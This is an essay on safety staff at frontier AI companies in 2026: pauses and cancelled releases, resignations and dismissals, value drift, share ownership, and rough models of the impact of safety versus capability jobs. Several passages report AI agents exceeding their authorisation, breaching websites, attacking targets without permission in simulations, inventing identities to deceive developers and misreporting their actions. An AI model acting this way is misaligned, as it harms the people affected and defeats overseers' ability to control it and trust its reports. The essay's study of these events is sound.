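Fear of losing staff may have contributed to OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without it. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Freedman is an outsider, so his claim is an informed guess, but it is plausible because top researchers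 are scarce and an OpenAI investor had separately told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after announcing the pause. OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level, and said that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. The threshold seems to have led to extra safety work, which was worthwhile, but it delayed the release of a model with critical abilities only briefly. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time.

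Anthropic made the opposite decision that month. In a 186-page report, it concluded that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had set out. Some of its staff were clearly worried about its safety practices, because several publicly endorsed Coxon's criticisms a few weeks later. If worried employees were enough to make a company pause, Anthropic would probably have paused before OpenAI did. However, Anthropic may have continued because its safeguards were better, as it claimed.

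More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition for "pacing the frontier". By August, all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. Axios found the term rather bland. The companies may have adopted it because a company can agree to pace itself without giving up anything in particular.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it kept to what the user had authorised and whether it honestly reported what it had done. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing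 new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Evidence from safety tests seems to have directly affected OpenAI's decision not to release its next Astra model. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, explained the decision to reporters, but that doesn't prove that Jain's team proposed the cancellation, or that Altman would have listened if the results had been a little better. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that Jain described a trade-off in training, where a model that never oversteps its instructions may also give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. Someone at OpenAI therefore had to decide how much overstepping to accept.

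OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The company had just admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Another incident so soon would have been very damaging.

The decision risked hurting OpenAI's business, so it is unlikely to have been the publicity stunt some people suspected. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that OpenAI announced it a day before its developer conference, that customers were promising to switch to Anthropic, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Jackson praises the decision but thinks it is reckless to leave such decisions to a private company, because its competitors may be less careful,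 and so may OpenAI next time.

OpenAI also kept the underlying model, planning to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base while working on the failings it had found. The earlier GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, although AISI reported on the day of the cancellation that the model attacked targets without permission in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. For instance, it had invented fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

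OpenAI cancelled the release only weeks after Heidecke and several other senior safety staff had left. Somebody still ran the tests, and Jain was there to explain the results. If Heidecke would have made the same recommendation, Jain's counterfactual impact was small, and more of the credit belongs to whoever built the tests and persuaded the company to take them seriously. But Jain may have kept a more deceptive model from reaching very many users if the next candidate for the job would have judged the results good enough.

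## Pressures to stay quiet and the effects of leaving

A head of safety systems who can stop a release is useful only while she is willing to recommend stopping one. Her pay and friendships at work can make her less willing to object, or less likely to notice problems. If she resigns, she escapes most of that pressure, but the company no longer has to listen to her.

### How a job can change someone's mind

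Value drift is a change in a person's aims or beliefs that comes from surroundings and incentives rather than from arguments they would endorse. It is hard to distinguish from learning. Suppose an engineer joins Anthropic thinking that a race with OpenAI is reckless, and two years later thinks the race is necessary. Evidence that outsiders can't see may have persuaded her, or she may have absorbed the view from colleagues whose jobs depend on it.

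Joe Carlsmith considered this danger before he joined Anthropic. He thought the company might be something of an echo chamber, and that people in general absorb the views of those around them. He had already published his main views on AI risk, so he can compare his later views with them, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. But he wouldn't promise to reject every idea that moved him closer to his colleagues, because some of their ideas might be right. This is reasonable, but working there may also affect how he judges whether his views have drifted.

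*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how drift can happen at Anthropic. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 to do capability research, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026. Much of Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier is that its rivals would be less careful. Zarkesh thinks this gives employees a reason to keep believing the worst of those rivals, because if OpenAI turned out to be just as worried about the risks, the work Anthropic's employees were proud of might have made the world more dangerous.

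According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, later wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually thought that pushing toward recursive self-improvement was desirable. Zarkesh had doubts before resigning, but did not see how much of the reasoning had been motivated until after leaving and talking to hundreds of people outside the company. Jacob Coxon noticed something similar in his four months at Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead.

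Yoshua Bengio has admitted telling himself that other people would find the solutions in time. He was mostly a university professor then, which suggests that love of the work, and not only a frontier company's salary, can lead people to believe whatever lets them continue.

All of this evidence is testimony from people who changed their minds. An employee whose views didn't change in three years at Anthropic has little reason to write a letter about it, and one whose views drifted completely wouldn't realize it. A better test would be to survey the same people about the risks before they join a company and again some years later, but nobody seems to have published such a survey.

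Experiments outside AI show that having a stake can change an honest judgement. In 1995, the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over the damages in a lawsuit about a road accident. Both members of a pair read the same evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. When people learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, those on the plaintiff's side guessed much higher than those on the defendant's, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the guesses were closer together and only 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Employees of an AI company resemble the first group, in that they see most of the evidence after joining the company.

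But joining Anthropic doesn't seem to stop people from being afraid. Nolan reports that two senior employees publicly supported Coxon's account of the danger while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said more senior employees were more worried.

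If Marks is right, drift at Anthropic affects what people conclude from their fear more than how afraid they are. Coxon told TIME that his colleagues had become almost resigned, accepting that the race was happening and concentrating on making their own work as safe as they could. That may be a sensible response to a race nobody can stop, but it also lets them keep their jobs.

### Whether safety staff should own shares

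Frontier companies pay their staff partly in shares, so a decision that protects the public can cost an employee money. Readers argued about this with Carlsmith and other Anthropic employees in the comments on his essay. One critic asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares at all. His job would include judging how Claude should behave, and the critic thought he should make sure he wouldn't lose a fortune if he concluded that further training was unsafe.

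An Anthropic employee who owns shares replied that the shares hardly affected their decisions, and that the good the money could do was worth the risk. The employee could not remember ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought other influences were far stronger, including friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of having inside information.

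One critic agreed that colleagues may distort a person's judgement more than owning shares does, but concluded that safety staff should refuse the shares and plan how to resist their colleagues' influence. The original critic added that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival depends on a particular decision. Even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are ambiguous, which is why society prefers that powerful people not have extreme conflicts of interest.

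A rough calculation supports the employee on one point. Suppose that a safety researcher owns $1 million in shares, that a pause in training would cut their value by 20 per cent, and that her objection makes a pause one percentage point more likely. On average, objecting costs her

$1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 = $2,000

That is too little to silence many people on such salaries. But an executive with $1 billion in shares who could make the pause 50 percentage points more likely would lose $100 million on average by doing so. Carlsmith also thought the conflict was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence.

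Resigning costs the researcher much more than objecting, because shares usually vest over time and employees receive them only if they stay. If none of her $1 million in shares has vested, she loses all of it by leaving, which is 500 times the cost of objecting. Shares are therefore a strong reason to stay in the job, though only a weak reason to keep quiet in a meeting. Wanting to stay may also make it easier to believe that the company does more good than harm.

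Carlsmith added in his reply that shares can cause trouble even for a person who sees the situation clearly, because what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. He said cash has some of the same effect, since an employee who annoys people may lose her salary. He wanted the money for donations, security, freedom to choose his later work, and perhaps children, but said he would give up the shares if his role or his understanding of the problem changed enough.

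He was less sure what the general rule should be. A company could pay its safety staff the same total amount in cash instead of shares, which would remove most of the conflict without making their jobs less attractive. If it instead made them give up their shares for nothing, researchers who care about both safety and money would have a reason to choose capability work. Paying cash is clearly better, but a new employee can seldom get a company to do this alone.

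Owning shares may also affect whether people listen to an employee. One reader thought that an employee with shares could be more persuasive inside the company, because colleagues would know she stood to lose as much as they did. But the public has trouble telling what is in a company's interest, and many people assume that talk of extinction is good for business, so an employee who wants to warn the public is better off without shares.

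### What employees and former employees can say

Carlsmith settled the rules for his public writing before he started at Anthropic. The company has to approve anything he publishes about his work there. He can write about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. He still expected confidential information, social pressure and lack of time to restrict him somewhat. He said that being unable to write roughly what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

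Rules like these protect employees who share opinions better than those who share evidence. Hubinger could say publicly that AI might kill everyone, but an employee who published the confidential test results that convinced them of this would probably be fired. The public then hears alarming opinions without the evidence and can easily dismiss them. Benton fears that a company could even lose control of its AI systems without the public finding out. Resigning doesn't solve this, because former employees usually still have a duty to keep the company's secrets.

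Until May 2024, OpenAI also restricted the opinions former employees could express about it. It paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. When they left, it asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that the agreement existed. Someone who refused could lose vested units, which were payment for work already done. Vox, which broke the story, later published company documents that allowed OpenAI to cancel the units of anyone who didn't sign within 60 days. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales where they could sell their units for cash.

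Departing OpenAI employees could lose most of what they owned if they refused to sign an agreement to stay silent. Companies often offer extra money for such agreements instead, so an employee who refuses is no worse off than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Everyone who signed had promised to keep the agreement itself secret, so it took someone who had refused, as Kokotajlo had, to make it public.

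Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to vested units, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents that allowed it. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his units. Two months later, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had forbidden criticism, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

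OpenAI had used these terms for years and dropped them within days of the publicity, which was almost certainly the reason. The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is almost no evidence of what they thought, because nobody could tell whether a former employee was quiet because they were content or because they had signed.

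### The OpenAI departures of 2024

When a safety-motivated employee leaves, the public may learn something, and she does something else with her time. The company loses her work until it finds a replacement, who may care more or less about safety than she did. Kokotajlo's departure turned out well in most of these respects. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly when it got close to AGI. OpenAI could presumably find someone else to do his forecasting and policy work, and his refusal to sign revealed something that dozens of other former employees could not safely mention.

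In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the right to warn about advanced AI. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism, provide an anonymous way to report dangers, and not retaliate against people who speak publicly when other channels fail. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Legislators had other reasons to include that protection, so the signatories deserve only part of the credit.

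Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI systems might take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. US Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it. OpenAI would have been very unlikely to let an employee publish such a scenario about a company so similar to itself, so Kokotajlo could have produced this benefit only by leaving.

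Other departures from OpenAI that year had more mixed results, and a person who leaves over safety doesn't necessarily slow the AI race. Jan Leike, of the superalignment team, joined a competitor, Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October, partly because he wanted fewer limits on what he could publish. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI. In April, OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a planning document with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He went on to write a widely read series of essays urging the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and founded an investment fund that bets on AI's growth.

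People who know the employees who left OpenAI disagree about how many did so in protest. In the comments on Buck Shlegeris's essay about ten worried people at a careless company, one reader counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. Another thought only one or two had quit because of its safety policies. A former OpenAI employee said that untrustworthy leaders had been a significant reason for leaving, but bad safety policies had not.

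Shlegeris had talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employers were incautious. Most had not directly criticised the companies afterwards. They mainly found working there very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Kokotajlo's resignation is therefore a poor guide to what a typical one achieves. Someone who leaves quietly tells the public nothing, so the value of leaving depends entirely on what she does next and who replaces her.

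### Coxon and those who left around the same time

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a post reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward AI that improves itself. His pretraining research was capability work, so no safety team lost a member. No competitor gained him either, since AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

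Anthropic lost very little when Coxon left. An ordinary researcher at a company of 1,000 adds perhaps 4.4 hours of progress a year, and Anthropic could hire someone else. If the attention Coxon attracted delayed powerful AI by one day, it had a larger effect than withholding his work for five years would have had.

Coxon revealed no new misconduct, so the attention he received is harder to explain than it seems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would force it to. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said years earlier that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, but Coxon persuaded people that those building AI meant it.

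Mills reports that Anthropic employees receive their first shares after six months and that Coxon left after four, so he gave up his shares by leaving. He still owned shares in OpenAI and could have profited from damaging Anthropic, its competitor, but his post was at least as critical of OpenAI, where he said many people had not taken in what was at stake. Support from Hubinger and Marks probably mattered as much as the lost shares. Coxon could accuse both companies of irresponsibility more freely than Hubinger and Marks could, but they could confirm that people still working at Anthropic shared his fears.

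Coxon's resignation led to the surge in public attention that Hiscott and Hendrycks described, and it also influenced Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier. Benton had planned to explain his reasons for leaving at some point, and he says Coxon's resignation made him want to do so immediately.

Coxon deserves less credit for what the companies did. OpenAI paused some of its frontier work before he resigned, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI research. The pause was also far from a general halt, since OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, according to Nolan.

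By late November, Anthropic had taken larger steps. Zarkesh credits it with admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work. Zarkesh also praises OpenAI for publishing closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text, which could help the companies agree on a pace. Coxon may have contributed to some of these steps, but the Hugging Face attack and the employees who stayed and signed the letter may have too. Coxon had also suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. The Trump administration opposed a pause, arguing that China wouldn't join one.

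Benton left Anthropic for a different reason. He didn't think he could count on governments to restrain AI companies while outsiders couldn't see what the companies were doing. At METR, he wanted to show that independent checks were possible, and he called for companies to report dangerous incidents and near misses. His move gave METR someone who knows how safety work is done inside a frontier company. That experience is much rarer among evaluators than at Anthropic, which still has many other experienced safety researchers.

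David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Outsiders rely on those reports to judge models they can't examine before release. OpenAI can replace him, but readers can't easily tell whether his replacement is as willing to include bad news.

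### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, so unlike employees who resign, they could not choose when to leave or prepare what to say. The news came out on 1 October, and the two sides have given very different accounts of the dismissals.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang managed programmes for the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no details.

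In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that Astra might be hard to monitor, and denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

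Korbak says a manager told him, but wouldn't put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and IT never acted on her request to remove it.

These accounts don't settle who is right. Wang's case, as she describes it, didn't involve raising safety concerns, which fits OpenAI's claim that it was enforcing its rules on information. Korbak's case fits the claim that OpenAI punished people for working closely with outsiders, unless he told METR something he clearly shouldn't have. OpenAI may have privacy or legal reasons for withholding details, but it is asking people to rely on its judgement when its trustworthiness is in dispute.

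Whoever is right, other employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong are safest telling outside evaluators as little as possible. Suppose an evaluator would learn of a dangerous result if any one of five employees mentioned it, and each has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. The evaluator would then learn of it 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If nervousness cuts each person's chance to 10 per cent, that falls to 41 per cent. OpenAI could limit the damage by stating exactly what employees may share with METR. The three also feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, which would be a greater loss than their jobs.

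### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

In the same week, Bengio wrote his appeal for employees to leave. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public, and said he wasn't judging those who stay. But he argued that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He had just spoken at the UN Security Council, where Altman and Dario Amodei also warned of the danger. He thinks their companies' actions don't match those warnings.

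Bengio also had somewhere for people to go. In 2025, he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people and will follow their safety instructions. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and Bengio said that it and similar groups needed time and people. Because he is hiring, his appeal to leave deserves some suspicion, just as an employee's reasons to stay do. But having jobs to offer also makes his advice more useful, because people give up more by staying when outside groups can pay for good research.

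His appeal is most convincing for people like Coxon and Zarkesh. A capability researcher who leaves because she fears a catastrophe stops adding to the risk, and gives up little influence unless she is senior. If many left at once, the effect could be noticeable. At an elasticity of 0.5, if 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers left, it would lose about 19 days a year until it replaced them.

For safety researchers, the appeal conflicts with advice Shlegeris gave in early 2025. He usually tells people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. He doesn't apply this advice to Anthropic, which has plenty of safety staff.

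The calculation for taking a job applies in reverse to leaving one. A researcher who moves from Anthropic to METR may do more good overall even if her own work becomes less valuable, because her replacement at Anthropic might otherwise have done something less useful. There is no such gain if she leaves a careless company that would not replace her.

Departures also change who remains. Benton describes colleagues who feel trapped because, if they stop, less conscientious people will take over, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would sign a letter against a reckless release. If ten of them resign and only one of their ten replacements would sign, the next letter has 21 signatures. If all of a company's worried employees followed Bengio's advice, the company could more easily ignore the few objections that remained.

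Coxon and Zarkesh both saw options besides quitting or keeping quiet. Coxon urged researchers not to carry on quietly with their work but to call for different conditions, and they can do that without resigning. Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to improve the course of AI development, but that its staff must first question whether their competitors are as bad as they assume, which requires some people to stay.

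A safety researcher has the most reason to leave if her company would replace her with someone nearly as good, if she has useful work waiting elsewhere, or if she could tell the public something that current employees can't. Being miserable is also a legitimate reason, because unhappy people seldom do their best research, and Shlegeris says it is a common one. She has the least reason to leave if she is one of the few people at the company who would notice a dangerous result.

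Staying seems to keep an employee's options open, because she can resign later but may not be able to return once she has left. But the option to resign is less valuable if the job makes her less willing to use it. If she had a 20 per cent chance each year of losing her willingness to resign over something serious, the chance that she would still be willing after three years would be only about half (0.8³ = 0.51).

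An employee can protect herself to some extent by living on much less than she earns and by telling people outside the company in advance what would make her leave. Carlsmith did something like this when he said he would leave if he could no longer write freely or if he concluded that joining had been a mistake. The first condition is better because his readers can see whether he is still writing. Anthropic wrote down in advance when it would stop, then changed its mind when stopping became expensive. An employee can change her mind too, but it is harder if her friends remember what she promised.

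## Adding up the effects for different jobs

The hours that one employee adds to capability and to safety can go into a single sum. The sum below is an illustration, because several of the inputs have never been measured. It assumes that 10,000 people do capability research and 1,000 do safety research, that they are all equally good, and that the output elasticity is 0.5 in both fields.

Adding one full-time capability researcher then multiplies the speed of capability progress by 1.0001^0.5, which adds 0.44 hours of progress a year. Adding one full-time safety researcher multiplies the speed of safety progress by 1.001^0.5, which adds 4.4 hours a year. The safety researcher adds ten times as much only because the safety field is a tenth the size of the capability field.

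In 2021, soon after he left OpenAI, Christiano made the same argument without numbers in *AMA*. He wrote that even if he worked full-time on pushing AI forward, he would be a small part of that effort, but that he was a much larger part of the work people would miss if AI arrived sooner.

The figure of 1,000 safety researchers is fairly well supported. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 600 people in technical safety work, but one reader noticed that its estimates for past years keep rising and suspected that the true number was 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200. The figure of 10,000 is much rougher. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), but that includes everyone from pretraining to sales.

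### How much acceleration a safety job can afford

Suppose that a share *s* of a safety researcher's effort ends up as capability. In a year she adds 4.4(1 − *s*) hours of safety progress and 0.44*s* hours of acceleration. Her work helps as long as one hour of acceleration does less harm than this many hours of safety progress do good:

10(1 − *s*) / *s*

The threshold is 10 if half of her effort improves capability instead of safety, 90 if a tenth does, and 1.1 if nine-tenths does. Some work counts fully as both safety and capability work, as training with human feedback arguably did. If all of her effort improves safety and half of it also improves capability, the threshold is 20.

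An hour of acceleration leaves both the safety field and governments with one hour less before powerful AI arrives. The safety field would lose that hour at the end, when it will probably be bigger, so the loss is probably more than an hour of progress at today's pace. The number of technical safety staff has been growing by 21 per cent a year. After five more years of that growth, there would be 2.6 times as many. Assuming an elasticity of 0.5, the field would then make progress 1.6 times as fast, so losing an hour would be equivalent to losing 1.6 hours today.

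Faster AI progress could also have some benefits. One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey said that if AGI comes sooner, fewer organisations will be building it at the critical time, although safety-minded staff will also have had less time to reach influential positions. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if AI arrives at a medium pace than if it arrives soon, mainly because a fast arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely. But it also estimates that the future is worth 55 to 90 per cent more at a medium pace than if AI arrives late, when authoritarian governments would have more influence. Someone who expects AI very late could therefore welcome a little acceleration.

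A ratio of 10 is hard to justify on any of these grounds, though some people seem to assume it. Another expert in the survey wrote that a talented person who chooses safety over capability has "double the amount of impact". In the illustration, that person adds 4.4 hours of safety progress and avoids 0.44 hours of acceleration. Avoiding the acceleration doubles their impact only if an hour of acceleration is ten times as bad as an hour of safety progress is good, and adds just a tenth if the two are equal.

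### When someone else would do the work

If there is a 50 per cent chance that the company would otherwise hire someone who does the same work, the expected good and harm of taking the job both shrink by half, so the job's overall effect is smaller but does not switch between harmful and useful. If the replacement would do less safety work, taking a job that seemed harmful overall can turn out to be useful.

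Suppose a pessimist thinks an hour of acceleration does as much harm as 15 hours of safety progress do good. Half of her effort at the company would end up advancing capabilities, so she values a year of her work there at 2.2 − 0.22 × 15, or −1.1 hours of safety progress. The company's second choice would put nine-tenths of his effort into capabilities, so she values his year at −5.5 hours. If the company would certainly hire him in her place, and he would otherwise work outside AI, she improves the outcome by 4.4 hours by taking the job, even though her own work does net harm. If he would have only an even chance of being hired, she improves it by 1.65 hours.

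This argument is reasonable, but anyone can use it to justify taking a job by imagining a bad enough replacement. An applicant seldom knows who would be hired instead of her, but she does know roughly whether people who share her fears usually apply for that kind of job.

### Three jobs compared

A researcher is choosing between a pretraining team, a safety team of ten and a safety team of 100. Her alternative is a safety nonprofit, where she would get half as much done because she would lack a company's models and chips. None of her work there would end up improving AI capabilities, but half of it would get done without her, so she would add 1.1 hours.

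Much of a safety team's work protects only its own company's models. If a team's achievements grow with the square root of its size, the 11th member adds 3.1 times as much as the 101st. If the 101st member's year counts as the usual 4.4 hours, the 11th member's year counts as 13.6. On both teams, half of the new member's effort ends up advancing capabilities. If she declined the job, the large team and the pretraining team would replace half of her work, but the small team would replace only a fifth because its company might well leave the post empty.

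The table gives the results in hours of safety progress a year. The first two columns of numbers show the effect of her work before accounting for what a replacement would have done.

| Job | Safety progress | Acceleration | After replacement | After subtracting the nonprofit job | The same, if acceleration is ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | 0 | 0.44 | −0.2 | −1.3 | −3.3 |
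| 11th safety researcher | 6.8 | 0.22 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 101st safety researcher | 2.2 | 0.22 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Most of the pretraining researcher's −1.3 comes from the nonprofit work she gave up. An engineer who would otherwise write banking software does only 0.2 hours of harm by joining, at least if an hour of acceleration sets safety progress back by one hour.

The 11th safety researcher does much more good at the company than she would at the nonprofit, provided the company uses her safety work. If it ignores more than about three-quarters of that work, she would do more good at the nonprofit.

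For the 101st, the company and the nonprofit are about equal, so details that hardly matter in other cases determine which is better. The company would be ahead by 0.6 hours if only a fifth of her effort went to capability, and the nonprofit would be ahead by 1.2 hours if her project would go just as well outside the company. 80,000 Hours calls the impact of working at a frontier company "hard to assess", which is a fair description of this case but less so of the pretraining job.

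When a safety researcher's effort drifts into capabilities work, the harm comes mainly from the safety work she no longer does. If the 101st researcher's share of effort going to capabilities rises from a fifth to a half, she loses 1.3 hours of safety progress and adds only 0.13 hours of acceleration.

### The assumptions that matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the threshold, starting from 10.

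| Assumption | Range | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a safety researcher's effort that ends up as capability | 10% to 90% | 90 to 1.1 |
| Capability researchers who set the pace | 10,000 to 1,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Her talent for capability work, compared with an ordinary researcher's | 1 to 10 times | 10 to 1 |
| Elasticity of capability research | 0.19 to 0.5 | 26 to 10 |
| Elasticity of safety research | 0.19 to 0.5 | 3.8 to 10 |
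| Safety researchers | 600 to 2,000 | 17 to 5 |

The share that ends up as capability changes the threshold most, by a factor of about 80. It is also the input she can influence most, since she can choose her project and notice when her manager changes it.

Companies keep many discoveries to themselves, so the estimate depends on which capability researchers are counted. If one company has 1,000 researchers and is well ahead, it will build powerful AI first regardless of what the others do. An extra researcher there brings powerful AI forward by 4.4 hours instead of 0.44, and the last column of the job table applies. An extra researcher at a company far behind may not bring it forward at all. Counting all 10,000 researchers is a better model if the leading companies are close together and quickly copy one another, which describes the race in 2026 fairly well.

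A reader of Christiano's answer questioned whether safety-minded people should be counted as ordinary capability researchers, because if they are right about AI risk, they have probably understood something about where AI is going that the rest of the field has missed. They could then contribute as much as a far larger group. The scaling laws are an example of such an insight. By 2026, however, every frontier company believed in training larger models, so a newcomer gains no advantage from believing in it too.

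A low elasticity for capability research would make safety jobs look better. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that most of the AI researchers interviewed thought the time it takes to run experiments would hold back progress if advanced AI joined in the work. Extra people don't shorten that time much. But many safety experiments need the same chips as capability experiments, and if both elasticities fall equally, the threshold stays at 10.

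The two fields may also grow at different rates. Another reader of the field analysis estimated that capability staff were growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If they grew by 35 per cent and safety staff still grew by 21 per cent, after five years there would be 17 capability researchers for each safety researcher instead of ten. Head counts will matter less by then, though. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern and hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. An automated researcher could work on safety as well as capabilities, so how a company divides its agents between the two could matter more than how it divides its staff.

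This all assumes that safety research makes a catastrophe less likely. If only a tenth of it does any good, the threshold falls from 10 to 1. Christiano admitted that his argument fails if alignment work doesn't help, but said he would then have more important reasons not to do it. He thought well-meant work is more likely to achieve nothing than to do net harm. That seems right for most safety researchers, so it makes sense to ask what the research is for before asking how much it speeds up AI.

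### Published estimates

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the net effect of all the safety-motivated people frontier companies have hired. Most existing estimates cover either the good a safety researcher does or the harm a capability project does.

*The impact you might have working on AI safety* uses readers' own estimates of when AGI will arrive, how it would go by default, when alignment will be solved, and how much they would help their organisation. The result depends mainly on whether the solution arrives before AGI. Suppose, for simplicity, that it could come anywhere from ten years before AGI to ten years after, with every gap equally likely. A researcher who brings the solution forward by 4.4 hours then has about a one-in-40,000 chance of moving it from after AGI to before. Only the gap between the two dates matters here, so bringing AGI forward by an hour would exactly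 cancel the benefit of bringing the solution forward by an hour.

Dividing the safety field's total impact by its number of researchers can overstate what one more researcher adds. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* gives the alignment field a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster, in cases where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work could plausibly matter, and divides that chance by the number of people in the field. A reader objected that 500 people would have far more than half the chance of 1,000. If the chance grows with the square root of the field's size, 500 people would have 71 per cent of the chance of 1,000. One more researcher among 1,000 would then add a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting disaster, half the average per researcher.

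*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* assumes a field of about 2,000 people. The paper says that some of them probably do more harm than good, though everyone seems to disagree about which ones, and that readers who think only 200 do worthwhile work can adjust the result. That adjustment would not change a typical newcomer's expected contribution, because each of the 200 would matter ten times as much but she would have only a one-in-ten chance of being among them. It would make a large difference for someone with good evidence about which group she belongs to.

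By contrast, *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that 400 hours of work by an engineer building a tool to automate coding would bring AI forward enough to shorten the lives of people now alive by about 17 years in total, or about 370 hours for each hour worked.

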